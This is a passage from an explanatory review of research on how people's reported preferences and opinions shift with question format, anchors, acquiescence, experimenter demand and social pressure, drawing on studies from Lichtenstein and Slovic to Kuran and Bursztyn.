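- The safe bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one chance of losing $1. Its expected value is $3.86.
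- The long shot has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances of losing $1.50. Its expected value is $3.85.

First, people say which bet they would rather play, and many choose the safe one. Then they consider each bet on its own and state the lowest price at which they would sell it. Suppose someone asks $3 for the safe bet and $5 for the long shot. Their prices imply that they prefer the long shot, even though they chose the safe bet.

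Someone who acted on all of these answers would be easy to exploit. If they owned the long shot, they would swap it for the safe bet, sell the safe bet for $3, and then pay up to $5 to get the long shot back. They would then own the same bet they started with and have up to $2 less.

In 1968 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that people's choices between bets followed the chances of winning, while their prices followed the amounts to win. They predicted that people would often choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, and published a test in 1971. Braga's *Preference Reversal* (2003) gives the results. With imaginary stakes, 42.5% of responses combined a choice of the safe bet with a higher selling price for the long shot, and only 3.1% were inconsistent in the other direction. When people played for real, the figures were 32.1% and 4.8%. Carelessness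 would tend to produce both kinds of inconsistency, so this imbalance is the main evidence that the reversals are systematic. The imbalance was much smaller, at 27.1% against 12.7%, when people stated the highest price they would pay for a bet instead of the lowest they would accept. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers who bet their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

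Their explanation is that people give more weight to whatever resembles the answer they have to produce. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust it down for the risk, but not by enough. The long shot needs a large adjustment from $16, while the safe bet needs hardly any from $4. Choosing between bets doesn't require naming an amount of money, so people give the prizes less weight.

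### Attempts to make the reversals go away

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments that they described in 1979 as "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". They suspected that people had answered carelessly because little depended on their answers. So they paid one group a flat $7 and let another play or sell bets for real money.

To get honest prices, they had each seller name a minimum price for the bet and then receive a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the minimum, the seller sold the bet for the amount offered; otherwise, the seller kept the bet and played it. Sellers gain nothing by misstating their minimum under this procedure. Someone who would be happy with $3 but asks for $5 will miss an offer of $4, and someone who asks for too little risks having to sell at a price they think is too low.

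Playing for real money did not reduce the reversals. Among people who chose the safe bet, 70% of those playing for money priced the long shot higher, compared with 56% of those on flat pay. In case the word "sell" had made people bargain, Grether and Plott also asked for the amount that would be exactly as good as the bet instead of a selling price, but the reversals remained.

Other economists had slightly more success in reducing these reversals. Braga reports that Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the nominal stakes a hundredfold and found that people who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the other one 45% of the time, compared with 67% for the same bets in Grether and Plott's experiment. Robert Reilly put the money on people's desks at the start and told some of them the bets' expected values, which made reversals less frequent, though still common. Practice may reduce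 them more. Harold Lindman found that people's prices agreed more closely with their choices by the sixth time they did the task.

### Which answer is at fault?

A reversal could mean that people's preferences are circular. They might prefer the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to some amount of cash, and that same amount to the safe bet. Economists call such preferences intransitive, and no ranking of the options can represent them. Or people may have a consistent ranking that one of the two methods measures incorrectly.

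In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman told these apart by adding choices between each bet and a sum of cash between the two prices. For the person who asked $3 for the safe bet and $5 for the long shot, the cash might be $3.50. If both prices were right, that person should prefer the long shot to the cash and the cash to the safe bet. Any other pattern shows which price is inconsistent with the choices.

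| Long shot or $3.50? | Safe bet or $3.50? | What is at fault | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $3.50 | Preferences run in a circle | about 10% |
| $3.50 | $3.50 | Price of the long shot is too high | about 66% |
| Long shot | Safe bet | Price of the safe bet is too low | about 6% |
| $3.50 | Safe bet | Both prices are wrong | about 18% |

In more than four-fifths of the reversals, people had put a higher price on the long shot than their own choices supported. The random-offer procedure guarantees honest prices only under some further assumptions about how people treat risk. The researchers addressed this problem by having participants play whichever bet they had chosen or priced higher, so only the order of the prices mattered.

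"Too high" means too high compared with the person's choices, so the test assumes that choices are the better guide. It also may not settle the question for other kinds of options. Researchers who later ran similar tests with smaller, sooner payments and larger, delayed ones found about as many reversals, but also a substantial number of circular choices. But when another group had people value bets in probabilities instead of money, that change and some allowance for random choice were enough to account for the reversals. This is good evidence that the unit of the answer matters. Slovic (1995) concluded more broadly in *The construction of preference* that people often construct their preferences while answering.

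### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

If people arrive at a price by adjusting a number they have in mind, an irrelevant number might work just as well as a starting point. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this in an experiment published in 2003. Fifty-five business students each turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price. For each of six products, they said whether they would buy it at that price and then stated the most they would pay for it. Some of the purchases were real.

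Students' social security digits made a large difference to what they offered, although they had no reason to think the digits hinted at a product's value. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. Ariely and his co-authors called this "coherent arbitrariness" because the overall level of the prices was arbitrary but the differences between products made sense.

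Later results are much weaker. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that anchors had very little effect on what people would pay for common goods, and none on their prices for lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, in which people said how much they would have to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. The effect went in the same direction but was smaller and not statistically significant. Together, the studies suggest that arbitrary numbers can shift prices, but that the threefold difference for the keyboard is not typical.

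Anchors have a far more reliable effect on guesses about facts. Klein and colleagues asked people to estimate quantities such as the height of Mount Everest after showing them a number clearly too high or too low. The effects were between 1.2 and 2.4 standard deviations, at least twice as large as in the disease problem. But people who don't know a mountain's height have nothing else to go on, whereas most people have some idea of what they usually pay for wine.

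### The answers on offer

A list of possible answers can act as an anchor too. In a German experiment from 1985, people reported how much television they watched each day. One group's scale ran from half an hour or less to over two and a half hours, while the other's ran from two and a half hours or less to over four and a half. More people in the second group reported watching for over two and a half hours, apparently because they took the middle of the scale to be normal. In a replication, Klein and colleagues found an effect of 0.49 standard deviations, almost identical to the original. These people were reporting behaviour rather than a preference, but people could make the same inference when asked how much they would like to spend or save.

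The spacing of the answer options can even reverse a conclusion about whether people seek or avoid risk. Researchers often measure attitudes to risk by asking people to choose between a gamble and each of a series of sure amounts. They estimate the gamble's value to a person as the midpoint between the lowest sure amount the person accepts and the highest they turn down. A value above the gamble's expected value counts as risk-seeking, and one below it as risk-averse. Using this method, Tversky and Kahneman found that people seek risk when they have a small chance of a gain and avoid it when they have a small chance of a loss.

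In *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2020) noticed that the sure amounts in such studies are usually bunched at the low end. For a 1% chance of winning £400, which has an expected value of £4, a typical list is £1, £2.70, £7.30, £20, £54.20, £147.30 and £400, so five of the seven amounts are above £4. The researchers compared this with a list that rises in equal steps from £0.40 to £7.60, with three amounts on each side of £4.

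The 240 British participants chose from both kinds of list. With the usual list, their choices were classed as risk-seeking 69% of the time for gains with a 1% to 25% chance. With equal steps, their choices were classed as risk-averse 87% of the time for gains of any probability. For small chances of a loss, the results changed in the opposite direction, from mostly risk-averse with the usual list to mostly risk-seeking with equal steps.

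Kusev and colleagues conclude that people construct their attitudes to risk during the task. But using midpoints to estimate people's values could by itself produce some of the difference between the lists. Someone who values the 1% chance at £3.50, whichever list they see, is slightly risk-averse. On the usual list they accept £7.30 and turn down £2.70, and the midpoint of £5 makes them look risk-seeking. On the evenly spaced list they accept £4 and turn down £2.80, and the midpoint of £3.40 makes them look risk-averse. This cannot be the whole explanation, because for a 10% chance the midpoint of the gap in the usual list is slightly below the expected value, which would make people look risk-averse. The evenly spaced list also stops at £7.60, so it cannot record the value for anyone who would hold out for £20.

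### Where the effects are small or absent

Some features of the context seem to make no difference. Klein and colleagues repeated two experiments with thousands of participants. In the original experiments, a faint picture of banknotes behind the questions had made people more supportive of the existing social system, and American flags in a set of photographs had made Americans more conservative. In the repeats, both effects were indistinguishable from zero. The changes that did shift answers altered the question itself, the numbers in it, or what people had just been thinking about.

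Stark and colleagues found no consistent difference between more and less educated people in how much the order of the questions about unions and businesses affected their answers. They had expected order to matter less for better-educated people, who they thought would consider fairness without a reminder.

Comparisons between groups are usually more reliable than the percentages themselves. In the same surveys, countries' levels of support under one question order correlated with their levels under the other at between 0.91 and 0.99, depending on the question, so both orders would have identified nearly the same countries as most permissive. But a comparison between two countries is reliable only if the order shifts both by a similar amount. When the question about a woman who wants no more children came first, support for legal abortion was 80% in one of the German samples and 73% in the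 Netherlands. When it came second, support was 60% in the German sample and 61% in the Netherlands.

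## Do people give the answer they think the questioner wants?

People's answers can depend on who is asking as well as on the question. Suppose a council employee asks a resident whether she agrees that the city should charge drivers to enter the centre. She might say yes because agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing (acquiescence), because she guesses that the council hopes for support and wants to help (a demand effect), or because she worries that opposing the charge would make her look indifferent to clean air (social desirability bias). She would say yes in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Reversing the statement would expose acquiescence, concealing the council's involvement would weaken the demand effect, and letting her answer in private would reduce the pressure to look good.

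### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Suppose 60% of residents agree that the city should charge drivers, and 55% of the same residents agree that it should not. The two figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of residents agreed with both statements. If nobody rejected both, 45% consistently supported the charge, 40% consistently opposed it, and exactly 15% agreed with both statements.

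Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025), applied this idea to surveys about false or conspiratorial claims. Such surveys usually ask whether people agree with a claim or think it true, and 27 of 28 earlier studies did this. Hill and Roberts asked 53 questions in the United States and China, randomly showing each person either the original claim or its negation. For all but one question, more people endorsed the claim when they could do so by agreeing with it than when they had to reject its negation.

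Some of the gaps were very large. When the statement was that the FBI director had told Congress about new emails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election, 64% agreed. When the statement was that he had not, only 22% disagreed. The bias also affected questions about how politicians should behave. While 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election they narrowly lose, only 52% disagreed with the statement that they "need not accept" it. Paying people for correct answers to factual questions did not remove the bias.

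Negating a statement sometimes does more than reverse its meaning, as the experiments with "forbid" and "allow" showed. Hill and Roberts therefore looked separately at 35 questions where they had only added or removed "not", with small changes to the verb. The bias was slightly larger for these than for the other questions, so ambiguous negations can't explain it.

Acquiescence matters most for rare beliefs. If 5% of people believe a conspiracy theory and a tenth of the others agree with any statement they see, 14.5% will appear to believe it, but about two-thirds of those people will not believe it. Acquiescence can also exaggerate differences between groups. People were more likely to agree with claims that suited their own politics. For the best-known fake news stories, the link between a person's ideology and their reported belief was 45% weaker when the statement was negated.

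Hill and Roberts propose asking half of the respondents each version and averaging the results. In the driving charge example, 60% support the charge by agreeing with the first statement and 45% by rejecting the second, so the estimate is 52.5%. This assumes that acquiescence raises one figure as much as it lowers the other. Support would be 60% if all of the 15% who agreed with both statements really wanted the charge, and 45% if none of them did.

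### Deference or carelessness?

People might acquiesce because they are agreeable, because they defer to a surveyor of higher status, or because agreeing is a convenient default when they don't know the answer. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by looking at who acquiesces. In 1960, Angus Campbell and colleagues showed that less-educated Americans had seemed more authoritarian in earlier research only because they agreed more often with statements in general.

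Hill and Roberts originally found more acquiescence among less-educated people too, but a data error had distorted their analysis. The survey company had entered −3105 as the education level of 14 people whose education was unknown. After Hill and Roberts removed these values, they found that people who reported more education acquiesced more.

*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes an attempt to explain this reversal. In August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment on the original type of online panel and on a better one, where they could check people's reported education against their profiles. In the original survey, the tendency to agree had raised endorsement of the claims by about 15 percentage points on average. In the repeat, it raised endorsement by 12 points on the same platform but only 5 on the better panel, where the effect was unrelated to education.

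The researchers concluded that inattentive and fraudulent respondents produced the link with education. Someone who falsely claims to have a postgraduate degree may also click "true" without reading the statement. Excluding people who failed attention checks only partly solved the problem. Much of the acquiescence in cheap online surveys is therefore probably carelessness rather than deference, since someone who hasn't read a question is unlikely to be trying to please whoever wrote it.

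### Helping the researcher

Research on demand effects began with the observation that volunteers in experiments seemed willing to do almost anything. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) describes asking some acquaintances for a favour and then telling them to do five push-ups. They typically asked why, while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment and were given the same instruction typically asked where to do them.

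Orne's team then looked for a task so pointless that volunteers would refuse to continue. They gave people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet, took away their watches and said the experimenter would return eventually. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, while people were still working. Others went on for several hours even when the instructions on a card were to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. When asked afterwards, they said they had thought it was something like an endurance test.

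Orne concluded that volunteers want to be "good subjects". They hope the study will succeed, so they look for clues to its purpose and try to confirm what the researcher expects. He called these clues the "demand characteristics" of an experiment, and they include rumours, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner and the procedure. For example, people who take the same test before and after a treatment will assume that their scores should change.

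The trials with the push-ups and additions were informal, with three or four people in each group. They also show people obeying explicit instructions, which is different from changing an answer to suit an unstated hypothesis. To change an answer for that reason, a respondent has to guess the hypothesis, want to confirm it, and work out which answer would help. Orne suspected that obvious clues could backfire, because people who realise what the researcher wants may make a special effort to be honest.

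### Telling people what the researcher expects

Researchers cannot easily observe what respondents think the questioner wants, but they can tell respondents which answer is expected and measure how much their answers change. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) did this for eleven standard economics tasks in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. About 19,000 people took part online, most through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

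In one task, people divided $1 between themselves and a stranger. Some read that the researchers expected people shown these instructions to give more than they normally would, and others read that they expected them to give less. A stronger version told participants that they would do the researchers a favor by giving more, or less, than normal. The table shows the average results for three of the tasks, in cents.

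| Decision | Expected less | Expected more | Favour: less | Favour: more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount given to a stranger, out of $1 | 32 | 38 | 25 | 43 |
| Amount put into a risky investment, out of $1 | 47 | 52 | 37 | 55 |
| Amount taken in a week instead of now, out of $1.20 | 77 | 77 | 66 | 80 |

Across all eleven tasks, responses differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations between the two stated expectations, equivalent to at most about 6 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. They differed by an average of about 0.6 standard deviations between the two requests for a favour, or at most 29 points, which is roughly as large as the later estimates for the disease problem.

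Researchers can use these gaps to bound the error in an ordinary experiment, where the instructions may unintentionally hint that people should be generous or selfish. If the hint is weaker than an openly stated expectation, the amount people would give without any hint should lie between 32 and 38 cents. People who saw neither statement gave 31 cents, which is within sampling error of the lower bound. If the hint might be stronger, the requests for a favour give a wider range, from 25 to 43 cents.

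The method assumes that people go along with the researcher's wishes instead of defying them. De Quidt and colleagues tested this by having 999 people do a task twice, with a request for a favour only the second time. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change their answer, and 5% moved the other way. The method also assumes that an open statement has more influence than a hidden hint, which cannot be tested directly. If Orne was right that people resist obvious cues, a subtle hint could sometimes have the larger effect, and the bounds would then be too narrow.

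### Changing an answer without confirming a hypothesis

Answers changed even less when political scientists told people the purpose of a survey. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated five well-known survey experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told only some of them the hypothesis beforehand. One experiment tested whether Americans are less willing to attack a country developing nuclear weapons if it is a democracy. Another tested whether people prefer news from outlets that favour their party.

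If people give the answer they think the researcher wants, telling them the hypothesis should make the experimental effect larger. Mummolo and Peterson found that it did not. In one survey, they told some people the hypothesis was that respondents would prefer friendly news outlets, and told others it was that respondents would prefer critical ones. Neither statement shifted answers toward the stated hypothesis.

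The researchers then offered some respondents a bonus of 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the effect of describing the country as a democracy grew by 14 percentage points. In an experiment on attitudes to people who claim welfare, the effect grew by 5 points, which was borderline significant. The bonus had no detectable effect in samples from a commercial survey company. So some people could produce the expected result when paid to, but few seem to have done so just to be helpful.

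Inattention may be part of the explanation. About a third of people could pick out the hypothesis from a list when nobody had told them what it was. Telling them raised that share by 14 to 19 percentage points in the first survey, so many people still got it wrong. The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses this objection, contrasting the reassuring result with researcher Gaurav Sood's argument about how noisy online surveys are. If people ignored the message, the experiment can't show how they would react to one they noticed, but it still suggests that similar people would miss the faint clues in an ordinary online survey.

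The two sets of results are more compatible than they first appear, because the studies measured different things. De Quidt and colleagues mostly measured whether a cue changes the level of an answer, while Mummolo and Peterson measured whether it changes the difference between two versions of a question. Suppose 50% support a policy in one version and 60% in another, and a hint of what the researcher wants adds 5 points to both. The difference is still 10 points, but both levels are 5 points too high. To increase the difference, people would have to shift their answers in opposite directions depending on the version they saw, usually without seeing the other one.

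These results are therefore more reassuring for a researcher studying the effect of wording than for a pollster, who needs an accurate measure of how many people support a policy. Both teams found that plainly telling people what the researcher expects has little effect on average. Only de Quidt and colleagues tested asking people outright for a favour, which changed their responses a good deal.

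Differences in people's answers can survive deliberate attempts to hide them. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, considered a dishonest researcher who asks participants, as a favour, to answer in whichever direction would spoil a result. They tested this on the tendency to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. Students would pay an average of $1.87 for a 10% chance of winning $10, which is worth $1 on average, and $6.33 for a 90% chance, which is worth $9. When the researchers asked for lower prices for the small chance and higher prices for the large one, the averages were still $1.74 and $6.11. But in large online samples, requests in opposite directions could create an apparent effect where the true difference was expected to be zero.

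Other recent evidence mostly points to small effects. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* covers topics including a moral dilemma and attitudes to social groups. Learning the hypothesis changed what people thought the study was about, but did not detectably change their judgments. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the economic research and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

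The effect in a particular study can be large even when the average is small. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies that gave people explicit cues. On average, the cues moved answers 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis, but a new result would be expected to fall anywhere from 0.46 standard deviations away from the hypothesis to 0.89 towards it. Some people may well overcorrect and answer against the hypothesis, as Orne suspected, and a researcher can't assume that the error in any one study is close to the average.

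### Looking good to the listener

People can show social desirability bias without guessing the researcher's hypothesis. A respondent may understate how much she drinks because she thinks heavy drinking looks bad, even if the interviewer hopes to find many heavy drinkers. Survey researchers often let people answer questions about drugs or sex on a screen or paper form because people tend to admit to more when they don't have to tell an interviewer.

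Studies of the dictator game, in which people divide money with a stranger, give some idea of how much being observed matters. De Quidt and colleagues compared their own results with four studies that varied whether the experimenter could find out how much each person gave, and one in Sierra Leone that varied whether a white foreigner was present. The average effect in those studies was about 21% of the amount given. The gap between the two stated expectations was 17%, and that between the two requests for a favour was 42%.

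Results varied a lot between studies. Two studies from the 1990s by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found that anonymity had an effect about as large as that of the requests for a favour, or slightly larger. A 2012 study by Franziska Barmettler, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder found that it had little effect. The economist George Loewenstein has suggested that people may infer from elaborate steps to guarantee anonymity that the experimenter expects them to be selfish. If so, part of the apparent effect of anonymity is a demand effect.

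The two motives are also hard to separate when both would lead people to the same choice. In the experiment where researchers asked some people for a favour, those who received no request gave the stranger 28 cents, those asked to give more gave 43 cents, and those asked to give less gave 25 cents. People may have been more willing to do a favour that also made them look generous. In the investment task, where neither choice is obviously more admirable, asking people to invest less had about as much effect as asking them to invest more.

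The questioner's identity seems to matter less when people do not meet the questioner. Mummolo and Peterson cite an online study by Ariel White and colleagues in which changing the researcher's apparent race and sex in the consent form had no discernible effect on the experimental results. However, a name on a form is a much weaker cue than a person in the room, and unchanged experimental results do not show that the level of people's answers stayed the same.

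Acquiescence and social desirability can push answers to the same question in opposite directions. An experiment with 8,290 people in seven countries used a method similar to a list experiment, which lets people admit to a belief without revealing which individuals hold it. People systematically underreported belief in eight conspiracy theories. Agree–disagree questions may therefore count some people who don't believe a theory and miss others who do.

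Averaging the results for a statement and its negation removes the error from acquiescence, but not the error from people hiding their views. Suppose 52.5% of residents support the driving charge, but some of them, making up 10% of all residents, hide their support because their neighbours hate the charge. Only 42.5% would then admit to supporting it. If acquiescence also shifts each result by 7.5 points, the original statement will show 50% support and the negated one 35%. The average is 42.5%, which is still 10 points too low, because people who want to hide their support will do so however the pollster phrases the statement.

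### When the effect is large

In the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, how the researchers expressed their wishes mattered much more than who took part. A representative American panel responded about as strongly as workers on Mechanical Turk. Women responded about 0.15 standard deviations more than men to requests for a favour, but not to statements of what the researchers expected. When some people did a task with real money and others did it with imaginary money, the real money made no clear difference, although the amounts were small.

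Stated expectations had their clearest effects, of 0.24 to 0.29 standard deviations, in three decisions about dividing money with another person. They had almost no effect on how people reported coin tosses or chose between earlier and later payments. This may be because few people have a firm idea of the right amount to give a stranger, so they rely on the researcher's opinion. A lack of firm opinions could also help explain why acquiescence was generally greater in China, where many of the conspiracy theories were probably unfamiliar because they were about American politics.

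A resident who already has a firm view on the driving charge and fills in a neutral online form is therefore unlikely to change her answer much to please the council. She is more likely to do so if she has hardly thought about the charge and is only asked whether she agrees with a statement, and more likely still if a council employee asks her in person and says that a yes would really help.

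## How do other people's opinions change what someone reports?

At a residents' meeting, five people in a row speak against charging drivers to enter the centre. A sixth came intending to support the charge but says she opposes it too, so the minutes record six opponents. She could have said this for any of three reasons. She may have taken her neighbours' opposition as evidence that the charge would not work. She may still want the charge but have said otherwise to avoid their disapproval. Or hearing people she admires speak against it may have made her want what they want.

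Her report is false only if she was avoiding disapproval. Otherwise it is accurate, but the meeting has changed her preference. A secret ballot would show whether she was hiding her view, because if she was, she would vote for the charge. Telling whether she learned something or came to want something different takes another test, such as showing her that the neighbours had relied on a false rumour about the price. She should go back to supporting the charge if she had only learned from them, but she has no reason to if she had come to share their dislike of it.

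### Agreeing with a wrong answer

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would go along with a group that was obviously wrong. Each participant sat with six to eight of Asch's assistants, and everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a reference line. In some rounds the assistants all gave the same wrong answer, most of them before the participant spoke. The 123 participants answered wrongly in 36.8% of these rounds on average, according to *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023).

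*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists present such findings, gives a slightly lower average conformity rate of about 32% and points out that most answers were therefore independent. About three-quarters of participants conformed at least once, and the rest never did.

Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland and analysed the answers of 202 students. Five assistants gave wrong answers in six of the ten rounds. Participants who were paid a fixed fee agreed with them 33% of the time overall, with rates from 10% in one round to 47% in another. When the assistants answered correctly, almost nobody made a mistake, so poor eyesight can't explain the errors.

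Other participants earned an extra Swiss franc for each correct answer, and their error rate was 25%. The difference suggests that some people on the fixed fee knew the right answer but gave the wrong one to fit in. Those who still made errors when paid for correct answers may have found a franc too little to make up for standing out, or may really have doubted their eyes.

Paying people for accuracy can instead increase conformity when the answer is hard to find. Franzen and Mader cite a 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues, in which 90 people did eyewitness identification tasks alongside two assistants who gave wrong answers. A chance to win $20 for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but raised it when the task was hard. We would expect this if people conform to fit in on easy tasks and to learn the answer on hard ones. The sample was small,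 but in a later online experiment, 391 people answered trivia questions after seeing the most popular answer, and payment also made them more likely to choose it.

### Giving an opinion after the group

Researchers can't pay people for giving correct answers to most political questions, because those questions have no correct answer. Franzen and Mader asked the same students five political questions. In some groups the assistants all answered yes, and in others they all answered no.

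| Should Switzerland give more… | Students saying yes when the group said yes | Students saying yes when the group said no |
|---|---|---|
| power to the federal government? | 27% | 3% |
| power to trade unions? | 72% | 29% |
| power to the employers' association? | 44% | 6% |
| liberties to citizens? | 81% | 33% |
| freedom to companies? | 46% | 8% |

Answers differed by an average of 38 percentage points between students pressured in opposite directions. A few unanimous strangers could produce a large majority either for or against stronger trade unions. Every student heard the assistants before answering, so there was no unpressured group for comparison. If the two pressures were equally strong, each moved answers by about 19 points. Franzen and Mader acknowledge that the students may have rarely thought about these questions.

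Because the students answered aloud, the results cannot show whether they changed their minds. Richard Crutchfield's 1955 experiments are better evidence on this question because his participants answered anonymously, so they had less reason to fear the group's disapproval. Of 50 people under group pressure, 58% agreed that society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 19% of 40 people who answered alone.

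One way to test whether other people's opinions change what someone reports is to compare public answers with private ones. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* identifies two problems with how researchers usually do this. First, they put different people in the public and private conditions, which makes the comparison less precise. Second, in the private condition only the real participant answers privately, while everyone else still speaks aloud. Being treated differently from the others may itself change the participant's answer.

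Learning and social pressure are even harder to separate in a discussion, where people hear new arguments as well as disagreement. In a 2018 study of 58 people by Daniel Mallinson and Peter Hatemi, 38% changed their opinion on a local political issue after talking about it face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. Only 8% did so after reading information that contradicted their view.

### Popularity as evidence

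Learning from others can mislead a group even when it is sensible for each person. Suppose the driving charge is equally likely to succeed or fail, and each resident's own judgment is right 70% of the time. The first two residents say it will fail. The third privately thinks it will succeed, but with two judgments against one, the odds are 7 to 3 that it will fail, so she also says it will fail. The others can't infer her own judgment from her answer, so everyone after her is in the same position and gives the same answer. A hundred residents could end up agreeing because of the first two opinions. Economists call this an information cascade.

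A similar process can affect what becomes popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran two experiments in which 14,341 people could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so they could compare how popular the same songs became among eight similar groups of listeners.

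In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than among people who chose independently. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. Some of that increase may come from screen position, since people may simply try whatever is at the top.

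Participants had no audience to impress, so fear of disapproval is an unlikely explanation. But download counts can influence which songs people try without changing how much they like them. People who never play a song don't find out whether they would have preferred it.

False popularity can also become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity ranking in a similar market with 12,207 participants. Most songs gradually moved towards their false level of popularity, although the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order.

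Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested the effect of a single vote on a news site where readers rate each other's comments. Over five months, they studied 101,281 comments, randomly giving some an artificial positive vote and others a negative one. Randomisation was needed because good comments attract positive votes anyway. MIT News reports that an artificial positive vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote for the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average. The 32% is a relative increase, so if 5 readers in 100 would normally vote for a comment, between 6 and 7 would do so after the artificial vote.

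A negative vote attracted more negative votes, but it also prompted other readers to correct it with positive ones, and the two effects cancelled out. Positive votes attracted more positive votes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the music market, suggested that the difference between positive and negative votes might reflect a generally positive mood on that site.

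The artificial votes might also have changed who voted, for example by attracting people who like to praise. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), a summary of the study, explains that the researchers could check for this because they observed the same users repeatedly. They found little sign of a different mix of voters, but similar users did vote positively more often. At least part of the effect was therefore a change in the opinions people expressed. Readers couldn't know that the artificial votes carried no information about the comments, so they may have been trying to learn from the votes.

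### Hiding a preference

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" in 1987 for misrepresenting one's preferences in public because of perceived social pressure. In his theory, people weigh the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves against the damage that honesty would do to their reputation. That damage shrinks as more people speak openly, so each person has a threshold number of others who must speak openly before they will.

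Suppose ten residents all privately want the driving charge. One will say so regardless of what the others do. Two will speak up once two others have, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others to speak first. Only one person speaks, so public support is 10%.

Then one of the residents who needed two others comes to need only one, perhaps because her son's asthma has got worse. She joins the person already speaking, and two speakers are enough for the other resident who needed two. With three people speaking, the person who needed three joins, and so on until all ten have spoken. Public support rises from 10% to 100%, although private support was 100% all along. If the resident who needed nine others had come to need eight instead, no one else would have spoken. Observers can't see the thresholds, so they can't tell which small change will set off a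 cascade.

In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) applied this theory to the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, which surprised both governments and protesters. People had hidden their dislike of the regimes, and this misled everyone, including themselves, about an uprising's chances of success.

The theory is hard to test in hindsight, because people who were content under the old regime have good reason to claim that they always opposed it. A growing protest could persuade people who had supported the government as well as encourage opponents who had kept quiet. East Europeans had protested before, so the crowds of 1989 may not have been the surprising part. A rival explanation stresses that their governments did not defend themselves with force that year.

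Kuran also argued that concealment can eventually produce real agreement. If critics stay silent for decades, younger people never hear the objections and may sincerely support the existing system. They would then support it even in a secret ballot, where their parents would have opposed it.

### Misjudging what others want

People may hide a preference from others who secretly share it. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that the vast majority of young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home. The men substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed with them.

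The researchers then corrected this mistake for some of the men, chosen at random. These men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, even though signing up was costly. Four months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2018 version of the paper).

The correction gave the men no argument for women working, and most of them already supported it. They had most likely held back because they expected other men to disapprove. Some may also have taken other men's approval as a sign that a job would be good for their own family.

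In a later survey of male and female students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working. The pattern differed markedly on three questions about how women's work affects the family, so the misperception may not extend to all beliefs about working mothers.

Research of this kind depends on learning what people privately think, which social desirability bias can distort even in a confidential survey.

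### Questions that hide individual answers

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without asking anyone about it directly. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group reads three harmless statements and reports how many apply to them, without saying which. The other group does the same with a list that adds a statement of the sensitive view. If the first group's average is 1.8 and the second's is 2.1, the extra 0.3 comes from the added statement, so about 30% of people hold that view.

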